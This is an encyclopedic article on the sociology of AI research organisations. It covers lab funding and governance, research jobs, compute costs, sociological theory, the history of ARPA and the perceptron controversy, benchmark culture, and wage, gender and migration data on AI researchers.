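# The sociology of AI research organisations: who works in them, how they are run and who steers them

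## The organisations, the jobs and the ways of studying them

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of designing, training and testing computer systems that do things people do by thinking. Companies, universities, non-profits and governments all employ people to do it. The sociology of AI research organisations is the study of who these people are, how their employers manage them and who chooses the problems they work on. Much of it concerns frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of ability. In these labs, capabilities research is meant to make models more able, while safety research is meant to make models behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Both kinds of research need compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

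The main dispute in the subject is over what determines the direction of AI research. Some observers think it is money and compute. Others point to the small number of researchers with the right skills, a few powerful leaders, beliefs that nearly everyone in the field shares, or governments. These explanations are hard to test against one another because they overlap. For example, a leader's power may rest on money, and the money may follow a shared belief.

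### Kinds of organisation

| Kind | Example | Who pays | What brings rewards | Who decides what to work on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab inside a large company | Google DeepMind, Meta | The parent company | Models and products, some papers | Lab heads and the parent's executives |
| Stand-alone lab | OpenAI, Anthropic | Investors and customers | Models and the revenue they bring | Founders, research managers, boards |
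| University group | Berkeley AI Research Lab | Public agencies, foundations, companies | Papers, citations, grants | Professors, within the terms of their grants |
| Non-profit | Allen Institute for AI | Donors and grant-makers | Whatever serves the mission: open models, tests, reports | Directors, with an eye on donors |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Tests and advice that officials can use | Ministers and the institute's directors |

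Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, the parent company of Google. Alphabet's *Item 1. Business*, the opening part of its annual report, describes a central research effort that develops frontier models to serve the company's businesses. According to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, the company as a whole bears the staff and computing costs of its general AI models, rather than the divisions that sell advertising or cloud services. The lab therefore does not have to cover its costs product by product. The site edgar.tools, which compiles company filings, lists $61.1 billion of research and development at Alphabet for 2025, about 15 per cent of revenue, but that figure includes everything else the company develops, so it does not show how much the lab costs. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also pays for its AI labs largely out of advertising.

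Sundar Pichai's remarks in Google's *Q4 earnings call* suggest what such a parent company counts as success. The chief executive told investors that Google's models led several rankings on LMArena, a site where visitors compare the answers of rival models, that customers had adopted Gemini 3 Pro faster than any earlier Google model, and that a new programming tool had 1.5 million weekly users. A talk to investors is better evidence of how a company presents its research than of what earns a scientist a promotion. Papers still matter too. DeepMind's work on the shapes of proteins won two of its scientists a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

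A stand-alone lab has no parent company to fund it, so it sells access to its models and raises money from investors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to the news site iAfrica. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and had 5,300 employees at the end of September that year, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Even a stand-alone lab can depend on larger companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with it for users.

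Anthropic has also been funded by buyers of its shares since 20 November 2026, when it announced that it had closed a sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers did not get a matching say in how the company is run. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, a trust elects most of the board and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of most other votes.

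University groups are smaller and are funded by grants that last a few years. A professor applies to a public agency, such as the US National Science Foundation, or to a foundation or company, and the grant pays for students and equipment. The professor picks the topic, but only from those that somebody will fund. Papers at the leading conferences help to win the next grant and, for younger staff, a permanent post.

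Non-profits vary more than the other kinds. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in 2014. It trains its own models, the OLMo series, and publishes their trained parameters, known as open weights, so that others can run and alter them. Other non-profits don't train large models. METR, in California, tests what the companies' models can do. The UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, also tests models and pays for outside research. Both METR and the UK institute rely on companies for early access to the most capable systems.

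### The jobs

A research scientist, who usually has a doctorate, proposes new methods and runs experiments to test them. A research engineer writes the software that prepares data, spreads a training run over thousands of chips and keeps it going when some chips fail. In practice the two jobs overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic call many people in both "member of technical staff", which makes it hard to count scientists from job titles.

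Safety researchers may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, study the network's inner workings or build tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. Their work sometimes overlaps with capabilities research, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product. Policy staff in companies write rules for the use of models and argue the employer's case to legislators. In non-profits and government institutes, they draft standards and advise officials. Professors raise money, teach and supervise. Doctoral students spend roughly four to six years in a university group, where they do much of the programming and experimenting. Many spend a summer at a company that may later hire them.

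The people who label data and rate models' answers are less visible. They often work for outside contractors, so a study that starts from a lab's payroll will mostly miss them. In *Field Theory*, the sociologist Alondra Nelson (2026) treats their work as part of the subject and points to research on labelling centres and piecework platforms with their own discipline and supervision.

### Why a frontier model takes so many people and chips

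A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training it predicts the next token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A program measures the error and then shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The prediction takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token and the correction about four more, hence the usual estimate of the total:

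C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. In Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index survey, reported parameter counts stay near one trillion. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the AI Index uses as its unit of computing capacity, might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large run, so 30,000 of them would need about three months. Many current designs use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the number of operations. Trial runs, failed runs and later rounds of training, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results, add to the total.

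*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers as well as training, and $3.15 billion on personnel. One equipment lease commits the company to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and some of its contracts require payment even for capacity it does not use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, working from the same filing, put its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $141 billion raised from investors (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). A lab with obligations this large needs revenue on the same scale, whatever its scientists would prefer to study.

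Building a model takes people as well as chips. One team gathers and cleans the data, another runs the cluster, and others work on training methods, tests, safety and the product itself. A mistake in any of this work can spoil a training run that costs many millions of dollars, so the teams have to work closely together.

Drug research is roughly divided between universities, which look for promising targets, and companies, which pay for clinical trials. Neil Thompson, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in 2023 that AI research is harder to divide, because a new function has to go on top of an entire existing model, which a company owns (Eastwood, in *Study*). Open weights have since weakened this argument but not eliminated it. Academics can now alter a published model, and even a small one can be capable if it is well made. Stanford HAI reports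 that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several tests, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. It may not match Grok 4 on other tests, and somebody still has to pay for the original training.

### Three ideas from sociology

An epistemic culture is the set of shared habits by which a research community decides what counts as good work and as evidence. The term comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, whose *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compared laboratories in high energy physics and molecular biology. She focused more on the "machineries" of a science, the instruments and methods that produce its results, than on particular discoveries. Kruse and Silvast, in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, conclude that a different machinery would have produced different knowledge. (Their "alignment" means cooperation between professions and is unrelated to AI.) Knorr Cetina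 also hoped to say something about modern society as a whole. That ambition drew criticism, and later researchers have mostly used the idea more narrowly, to explain why specialists from different fields find it hard to work together.

The most conspicuous research tool in machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's models, is the benchmark, a standard test with a fixed method of scoring. *Position* (2026), a polemic which argues that the field should value ideas above scores, borrows the phrase "epistemic monoculture" for this reliance on benchmarks, but grants that the field cannot do without them. A test that everyone accepts can direct thousands of researchers without anyone giving an order, which gives whoever writes it an influence over the field's direction that organisation charts don't show.

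The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought of science as a field, a contest for resources and standing among people who hold unequal amounts of both. In *La spécificité du champ scientifique* (1975), he described the prize as scientific authority, which combines technical ability and social power. *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* (1991) distinguishes between the authority scientists gain when competitors recognise them for solving a problem those competitors respect and the authority an institution confers through a chair or the headship of a laboratory. The less autonomous the field, the more easily people with institutional power can pass for scientific authorities.

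Bourdieu argued that a scientist in an autonomous field can win only by producing arguments and results that rivals cannot dismiss, so power alone does not decide what is true. Those rivals are also nearly the only audience for the work, whereas a frontier lab must also satisfy paying users and investors. Bourdieu adds that opponents in a field share assumptions so basic that they never argue about them, so his account includes shared belief as well as money and rank. The theory's weakness is that almost any choice of topic can look like a career investment after the fact, so it is testable only when it predicts which researchers will choose which topics.

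Research or regulation is captured when it comes to serve the industry it should study or oversee. Definitions of regulatory capture differ in breadth. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. A charity's successful campaign would qualify. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, quote a narrower definition, in which agencies consistently adopt the policies that regulated companies favour. Even the narrower definition does not distinguish capture from honest agreement, since an agency may adopt a rule that companies like because the rule is good. Showing capture requires some evidence of what the agency would have done without the companies' influence. AI is a plausible place to look for capture because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most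 of the resources, and officials often have to ask those same firms how it works.

Companies can also capture research. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker argued that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and compute controlled by a few companies, and that this gave them influence over universities that wanted to take part. Birhane and colleagues list some of the channels of influence: professors who draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name, doctorates sponsored by companies, joint grants, and internal research that companies publish selectively. None of these proves that a given result is wrong or that a professor changed topic to please a sponsor.

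People also interpret the same facts in opposite ways. Google and Meta gave researchers TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software that much academic work runs on. Eastwood reports that Thompson and his co-author Nur Ahmed count this software among industry's contributions. Whittaker, however, sees control over such tools as a source of the companies' power.

### Kinds of evidence

Payroll and hiring records show who works where, what they earn and when they leave, but seldom why. Counts of papers and citations trace topics and institutions over decades, but they miss work that companies don't publish. Surveys record what researchers say they believe, but the people who answer differ from those who do not, which distorts the results (a selection effect). Fieldwork, in which a researcher spends months watching people work, gives the closest view of how decisions are made, but the lab has to agree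 to it and may not resemble other labs. Court records contain private emails and sworn testimony, sometimes about the meetings outsiders most want to know about, but they exist only where somebody sued, and the lawyers on each side choose what to put before the judge.

Frontier labs are hard to study by any of these routes, because they control so much of the evidence. Industry produces most of the leading models, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI, though outsiders can still estimate training compute. Nelson regards this opacity as a commercial strategy more than a technical necessity. Companies can reply that published details would help rivals and people who want to misuse the models, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive matters more.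 Former employees could settle some of this, but a few have signed non-disparagement agreements, in which they promise not to criticise the company.

Selling shares to the public makes a company a little more open, because the law then requires it to describe its finances, governance and risks. Anthropic's filing runs to more than 300 pages, about 94 of them on risks. Nolan reports that one of the listed risks is that employees who joined for the safety mission might lose faith in it and leave. Companies write such passages partly to protect themselves against investor lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence that anyone at Anthropic has lost faith.

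## Historical studies: how funders and rival groups shaped AI before the large labs

Before technology companies outspent governments on AI, the Department of Defense provided much of the field's funding in the United States. Historians and sociologists have reconstructed that period from interviews, archives and old papers. Knowing which of the rejected ideas later worked gives them an advantage over people who study today's labs.

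### An establishment built on defence money

AI took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Most of the field's leaders over the next three decades worked on symbolic AI, in which a programmer represents knowledge as symbols and writes rules for manipulating them. A smaller group worked on neural networks, which consist of simple connected units and learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections.

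*Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence* (1982), by the sociologist James Fleck, describes how a small circle of researchers kept its leading position in the field. This "establishment" worked at a few American universities, chiefly MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with money from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). AI programs needed large, expensive computers, so researchers outside the circle found it hard to compete.

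*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how ARPA funded early AI research. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's computing programme from 1962 to 1964, believed in funding people rather than projects. In 1963 ARPA gave MIT $2.2 million, over $20 million in 2023 money, and much of it went to Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth group. For three decades, leading researchers at the three universities received grants of two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who benefited from the system, recalled that students of Minsky or a few other leaders were "in".

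It is less clear whether ARPA steered the researchers or the researchers steered ARPA. Feigenbaum remembered 20 or 30 grant-holders meeting for a few days to talk science and help ARPA's staff plan the next year or two of projects. When the agency needed military reasons for the work, the staff wrote them themselves because they found the researchers' attempts so poor. Feigenbaum's memories are fond, but a history that DARPA commissioned supports them. The history reports that programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and judged a project partly by how nervous the speaker looked.

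John McCarthy, a Dartmouth organiser and a member of this establishment, accepted that outsiders could study it. In a draft book review kept by SAILDART (1988), an archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, McCarthy wrote that science is partly a social activity and that its development may depend on the institutions that support it. Fleck's account shows who had the money, but not whether a better-funded rival would have done any better. The perceptron is the best case for examining that question.

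### The perceptron controversy

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, published the first model of the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957. The US Navy backed it. An Open University page quotes a *New York Times* report that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence".

In its simplest form a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. After a wrong answer, a rule adjusts the weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert, also of MIT, asked what such a machine could not do with any weights at all. The best-known example is "exclusive or": answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The machine then has to satisfy four conditions:

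- neither input on, answer no: 0 ≤ t
- only the first on, answer yes: w₁ > t
- only the second on, answer yes: w₂ > t
- both on, answer no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is zero or more, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth.

Rosenblatt's machines also had a fixed layer of detectors, each connected to part of an image, before the adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert proved that these machines had limits too. For example, such a machine can tell whether an image contains an odd number of black dots only if at least one detector is connected to the whole image, however many smaller detectors it has.

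An extra layer of adjustable units, now called a hidden layer, solves the "exclusive or" problem. One hidden unit comes on if either input is on, another comes on only if both are, and the output is yes when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers in the 1960s knew this, but they had no good general method for training the hidden units. Minsky and Papert suspected, but did not prove, that the extension to more layers would be "sterile".

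Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks had no future. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, calls this reading the official history and attributes it to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own authorities and way of allocating money. Researchers who worked on the problem could take the proofs as a reason to reject the whole approach or to work on hidden layers, depending on whether they were critics or supporters.

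An earlier thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), sets out the theory behind this argument. It starts from the idea that scientists can always find grounds to challenge a result, so a sociologist has to explain why they stop. Olazaran argues that a dispute closes when one side can no longer match the other's allies and resources. Laboratories and careers then grow up around the winning view, and the losing one becomes steadily harder to defend. The perceptron dispute is an unusually good test of this theory because it closed in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s, when the losing side returned with better results.

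Olazaran goes further, arguing that technical superiority results from the settling of a controversy and so cannot be what settles it. This is hard to accept in full, since the contradiction above holds no matter who pays the person checking it. The social explanation is much stronger as an account of why a whole line of research was abandoned after a theorem about one kind of machine.

Money probably mattered more than *Perceptrons*. According to KubeDojo's online history *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran quotes a Navy research official, Marvin Denicoff, on how far ARPA's support for symbolic AI exceeded the Navy's support for Rosenblatt. ARPA's large grant to MIT came six years before *Perceptrons*, so the book cannot have created the imbalance. In *One AI or Many?*, on Daily Papert, Papert later retold the standard story as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, with "Lord DARPA" as the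 source of the money.

Accounts differ on whether Minsky and Rosenblatt were personally hostile, though Olazaran's argument does not depend on it. Koch and Peterson write that Minsky disliked Rosenblatt and felt threatened by the publicity around the perceptron. According to a reference entry published by EPFL, a Swiss technical university, the two had known each other since their schooldays in the Bronx and stayed friendly.

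The technical reply is that neural networks would have failed in the 1970s anyway. A commenter in an online discussion of *The perceptron controversy* notes that early computers saved money by reusing one small processing circuit for everything, whereas a neural network built in hardware needs many circuits working at once. Later events partly support this reply. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation, which trains hidden layers by working backwards from the error to find how much each weight contributed to it. Interest in neural networks revived, but by the late 1990s many researchers had left them for other statistical methods. This second decline involved no hostile book, and Koch and Peterson attribute it to slow processors and the difficulty of training.

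The hardware argument does not explain why ARPA was so patient with symbolic AI. Symbolic programs were also stuck on toy problems in those years, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and simulated block worlds. Both approaches needed better computers, but ARPA kept funding only symbolic AI.

### Contests with a score

ARPA lost patience with AI in the late 1980s and stopped giving grants with few conditions. Companies had sold expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists, for jobs as hard as medical diagnosis. The systems disappointed their buyers, and start-ups closed.

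According to Koch and Peterson, who interviewed 45 people from across the field, the replacement came from Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition. In 1985 Sears proposed a contest. Each team would build a program to transcribe speech, DARPA would test it on recordings the team had not seen, and the team with the most accurate program would win the grant. Every team would have to share its methods.

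Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987. A rule-based speech recognition system from Carnegie Mellon competed against a statistical one from the firm BBN. The statistical system chose the most likely words given the sounds. It unexpectedly won by a narrow margin, and the next year it won easily against a field with five more teams. Linguists had dismissed the method as "dumb engineering", and a panel of experts might well have rejected it, but the contest was scored without regard to expert opinion.

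This was the model for the modern benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components: a task, a dataset divided into a training part and a test part, a measure of success and a public ranking. In MNIST, a benchmark that researchers at Bell Labs put together in the 1990s, the task is to recognise handwritten digits. Researchers train a program on 60,000 labelled images and then count its mistakes on 10,000 others. Yann LeCun and colleagues published results in 1998 that included these three:

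| Place among the three | Method | Mistakes in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | LeNet-5, a neural network | about 95 |
| 2 | Nearest neighbour: copy the label of the most similar training images | about 500 |
| 3 | Linear classifier: one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit | about 1,200 |

Anyone can read a table of accuracy scores without first agreeing on a theory of vision, but the table leaves out how long each program took to train, how many examples it needed and whether a person could follow its reasoning. Koch and Peterson note that early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave researchers a reason to look for methods that learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these graphs.

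Small differences at the top of a ranking also mean less than they seem to. A method that makes 95 mistakes instead of 100 has classified only five more images correctly, which could easily be luck. *Position* cites studies in which the order of methods depended on the test set, or random variation between training runs was larger than the reported gain.

Koch and Peterson's main claim is that benchmarks eventually narrowed the field. When a paper needs a record score to get into a leading conference, the safest plan is to take the current best method and improve it slightly. They counted papers by method in about 90,000 publications from 1993 to 2018. Work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) took off in 2013, while the number of papers on rival methods stayed roughly flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

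Several families of methods had flourished under benchmarks for about 25 years, so benchmarks alone do not easily explain why the field narrowed when it did. Koch and Peterson argue that computers and datasets had been too small for any one method to pull ahead, and that reviewers and theorists still cared about things other than accuracy. The narrowing therefore required both a single measure of success and a method whose score kept rising with more data and compute. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper with the same argument, adds that large neural networks are so opaque that reviewers had little except the score to judge them by.

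*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, a book hosted by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s, which would mean that DARPA revived them rather than invented them. It accepts that benchmarks give big technology companies an advantage, but credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress. A simpler objection to the word "narrowing" is that scientists are supposed to drop methods that perform worse. Koch and Peterson cannot show what the other methods would have achieved with the same money and chips.

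### How the neural-network researchers came back

In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) mapped which of the 100 most cited authors appeared together in the reference lists of 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence. These researchers fell into two camps, symbolic and neural. In a second comparison, covering 1935 to 2005, symbolic work gained the upper hand in the early 1960s and neural networks regained it only in the mid-1990s.

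That seems to contradict the decline of neural networks in the late 1990s only because the two studies measure different things. Cardon and colleagues compared neural networks only with symbolic AI, which was shrinking, but neural networks were by then losing to other statistical methods.

When funding was scarce, neural-network researchers depended on other disciplines and other funders. Some of the leaders were psychologists. LeCun worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, where reading handwritten digits had commercial uses. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto.

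Neural-network researchers had their breakthrough in 2012 in the ImageNet contest, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. A computer-vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the best conventional entries had error rates of about 27 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the network built by Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky. The researcher was speaking six years later and clearly enjoyed telling the story, so the figures may be off, but Koch and Peterson also put the gap at more than ten percentage points. Krizhevsky's network beat the specialists' programs without using what they had spent years working out about which features of an image matter.

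At the meeting where Krizhevsky presented the result, someone asked LeCun whether these models differed from those of the 1980s. LeCun replied that they were exactly the same. The winning network, AlexNet, did closely resemble one that LeCun had designed in 1989, but it had 60 million parameters where the older one had about 10,000. Krizhevsky could train it because Nvidia had developed graphics chips for video games and film effects, which no funder of AI had planned.

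The researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), said that deep learning had carried a stigma until striking results on a benchmark everyone understood changed people's minds. Benchmarks, which Koch and Peterson blame for the later monoculture, therefore also let a marginal group into the field. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded their own conference for deep learning in 2013. Google bought Hinton's start-up the same year.

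### From defence agency to company

ARPA's early funding determined who could do AI on a large scale, and those people largely chose the problems. After 1985 DARPA chose the problems and the measure of success but left the method open, and a method that few experts respected won. Funders in these cases had a great deal of power over which lines of work grew and which barely survived, but much less over which would eventually work. Neural networks survived long enough to benefit from cheap graphics chips partly because no single funder controlled all the money.

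Companies gradually took over the contests as well. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) single out the Netflix Prize, a film-recommendation contest, as a step in making competition a goal of machine-learning research. Koch and Peterson report that by 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI research, while the US government was spending a little over $6 billion.

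DARPA paid outsiders and made contestants share their methods, while a frontier lab employs the researchers, controls the data and compute, sells the result and can keep the method secret. DARPA also had good reason to want accurate scores, because it was deciding whom to fund, whereas a company publishes its own model's scores as advertising. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that the benchmarks developers highlight now serve market positioning more than scientific measurement, and that many of those presented as tests of general reasoning mostly test science and mathematics.

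Some of the people Koch and Peterson interviewed at Apple, Google and Microsoft doubted that competition between companies would protect unfashionable ideas, even though a researcher whom one lab turns down can try another. An anonymous principal scientist at Apple said that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. If every lab reasons this way, they may all turn the researcher down.

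## Payroll, migration and hiring records: who the researchers are, what they earn and where they move

Companies have been bidding hard for people who can improve large neural networks since Krizhevsky won the 2012 ImageNet contest, though researchers with unfashionable ideas may struggle to find a lab that wants them. Lists of papers are a poor guide to this market because many researchers stop publishing when they join a company, but their employers still have to report their wages.

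### Linking papers to payrolls

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) follows 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021, using wage reports from state unemployment insurance that cover more than 95 per cent of private-sector jobs. The team took each author's name and institution from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers, and searched Census Bureau records for people with that name near the institution. They then checked which of those people had drawn a wage there within two years of the paper's publication. This matched 63 per cent of the author-paper pairs.

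The study's definitions are broad. An AI researcher is anyone whose papers fall most often into one of seven fields, which include data science and mathematical optimisation as well as machine learning. "Industry" means every employer outside higher education, including hospitals and non-profits. An engineer who runs training on thousands of chips but has never written a paper is not counted. The study therefore covers publishing scientists in general, and the staff of frontier labs are probably only a small part of it.

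On these definitions, industry employed 48 per cent of AI researchers in 2001 and 68 per cent in 2019, the last year in the series and three years before ChatGPT was released. Between about 2000 and 2020, the number of AI researchers in the sample grew in both sectors, from 3,800 to 12,000 at universities and from 3,500 to 22,500 in industry.

| | Industry, early 2000s | Industry, around 2020 | Universities, early 2000s | Universities, around 2020 |
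| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median age | 39 | 37 | 42 | 42 |
| Women | 19% | 23% | 16% | 29% |
| Women among the best-paid tenth | 11% | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Pay at the edge of the top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 | $183,500 | $185,700 |
| Pay at the edge of the top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million | $301,000 | $392,000 |

Between 2001 and 2021, the gap between industry and university pay at the 99th percentile grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to $1.5 million in 2015 dollars. Among scientists in all fields, it grew by 75 per cent. About 22,500 people worked in industry, so the top 1 per cent, who earned more than $1.94 million, were roughly 225 people. The study does not show how much more they earned. It counts shares when they vest and options when employees exercise them, but not later gains in the shares' value, so it probably understates what the best-paid people made.

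Average pay for AI researchers at universities fell by 22 per cent after inflation. Akcigit and colleagues think this is mostly because the field took in more doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn less, not because professors took pay cuts.

In 2011–2021, women in industry earned on average 72 per cent as much as men, and women in universities earned 83 per cent as much. Among the best-paid tenth in industry, the ratio fell from 80 per cent in the previous decade to 72 per cent. The wage records do not include hours, so it is hard to separate unequal pay for the same work from differences in the work.

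Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the ratio of men to women among AI authors and inventors has barely changed since 2010 in almost every country it covers. Saudi Arabia has the highest share of women, at 32.3 per cent, while in Brazil, South Korea and Japan more than 80 per cent are men. These figures come from Zeki, a British company that sells data on technical staff. They are hard to reconcile with the Census-linked study, in which women's share across industry and universities combined rose from about 17 to 25 per cent. Some of that rise may have come before 2010, and Zeki counts a much larger group, with 220,520 people in the United States alone.

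Most AI researchers in American industry were born abroad. The US-born share fell from 51 per cent in 2001–2010 to 45 per cent in 2011–2021, while the Chinese-born share rose from 15 to 19 per cent and the Indian-born share from 8 to 10 per cent. The number of US-born researchers still grew by about 4,300 over the same period, so companies did not replace Americans with foreigners. Because the field grew faster than the domestic supply of researchers, the government has some influence over it through visas.

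### What changes after a move to industry

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left a university for industry between 2004 and 2018 with researchers of the same age and field who moved from one university to another. Because both groups changed jobs, the comparison removes some of the difference between people who leave and people who stay. Before the move, 65 per cent of those who left for industry published something in a given year. Three years after the move, that share had fallen by 30 percentage points and their number of papers by about 65 per cent, relative to those who moved between universities.

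The leavers also patented 530 per cent more, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, the University of Chicago centre that published the study. The working paper's appendix gives the starting point as about 0.06 patents a year, so the average leaver went from one patent every 17 years to one every two or three. Even so, fewer papers and more patents suggest that companies keep more of the work to themselves.

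The leavers' pay rose by 63 per cent relative to that of researchers who moved between universities. But according to the appendix, the comparison group had earned about 58 per cent more than the leavers before the move and had published more papers. The leavers were probably more junior on the whole, and the raise was roughly enough for them to catch up.

Many of the academics who left for industry may have been students. A doctoral student who has published a paper and earns a wage as a teaching assistant counts as a university researcher, and is recorded as an academic leaving for industry if they graduate and join Google. This could explain much of the difference by age. In 2021, 6.6 per cent of university AI researchers under 40 left for industry, compared with 1.1 per cent of those aged 40 and over. The rate for those under 40 was 4.4 per cent in 2010. Most established academics stay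 where they are, although some famous professors do leave.

After 2017, researchers under 40 moved increasingly to firms the study calls incumbents, which are at least 20 years old and have at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of these moves rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent, while the rate of moves to other employers stayed at 2.6 per cent. Akcigit and colleagues connect this to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and it favours whoever has the most data and compute. The explanation is plausible, but some of the increase may come from Google being counted as an incumbent only from around 2018, because it was founded in 1998. Meta never qualified because it was founded in 2004.

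Some academics work for a company without leaving their university. The share of university AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 per cent in 2017–2021, and those figures leave out most consulting. It is unclear whether the rise has continued. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that some professors see no change in how often labs agree to joint appointments, while one at New York University thinks competition for talent has made these appointments rarer.

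### Where new PhDs take jobs

Newer figures on first jobs are evidence against a steady drain from universities. Stanford HAI reports that among new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry, universities or government, industry's share fell from 77 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent in 2024. The number going into industry still rose slightly, from 280 to 288, but the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145.

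Stanford HAI takes this as evidence against a "brain drain". It counts against an exodus, but 66 extra academics over two years is a small number to draw conclusions from, and some of them may hold temporary research posts that lead to company jobs.

The next year's data moved the other way. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the source of Stanford HAI's figures, covers 2024–25 degrees in all of computing. Industry's share of new US computing PhDs fell from 63.1 per cent in 2022 to 54.8 per cent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 per cent in 2025. The academic share fell from 40.1 per cent in 2024 to 33.1 per cent in 2025. AI graduates may have behaved differently, but the one-year reversal is a reason not to infer a trend from the AI figures.

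These shares also leave out everyone whose job the department did not know. According to the Computing Research Association, that was 578 of 2,093 graduates in 2025. Industry's true share could have been anywhere from 45 per cent, if none of them went into industry, to 72 per cent, if all of them did. Some departments also do not answer the survey, and the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the average response rate among US institutions at 73 per cent. Gaps of this size could easily produce a change of six or seven points from one year to the next.

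### Fewer researchers moving to the United States

*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. The full report describes the measure as net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures, which can fall sharply even if just as many people arrive. For example, if 1,000 researchers arrive each year but the number leaving rises from 700 to 970, the net gain falls from 300 to 30, or by 90 per cent. A country that has trouble attracting researchers would need a different policy response from one that has trouble keeping them.

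The United States still gains more researchers than it loses. Stanford HAI gives its net flow as 26 in 2025, a rolling average over 12 months, down from a peak of 324.6 in 2022. India had the largest net loss, at 16.9. These flows are tiny compared with the 220,520 authors and inventors already in the United States, more than four times as many as in second-placed India. The figures come from Zeki, whose data exclude China and therefore everyone who works at a Chinese lab.

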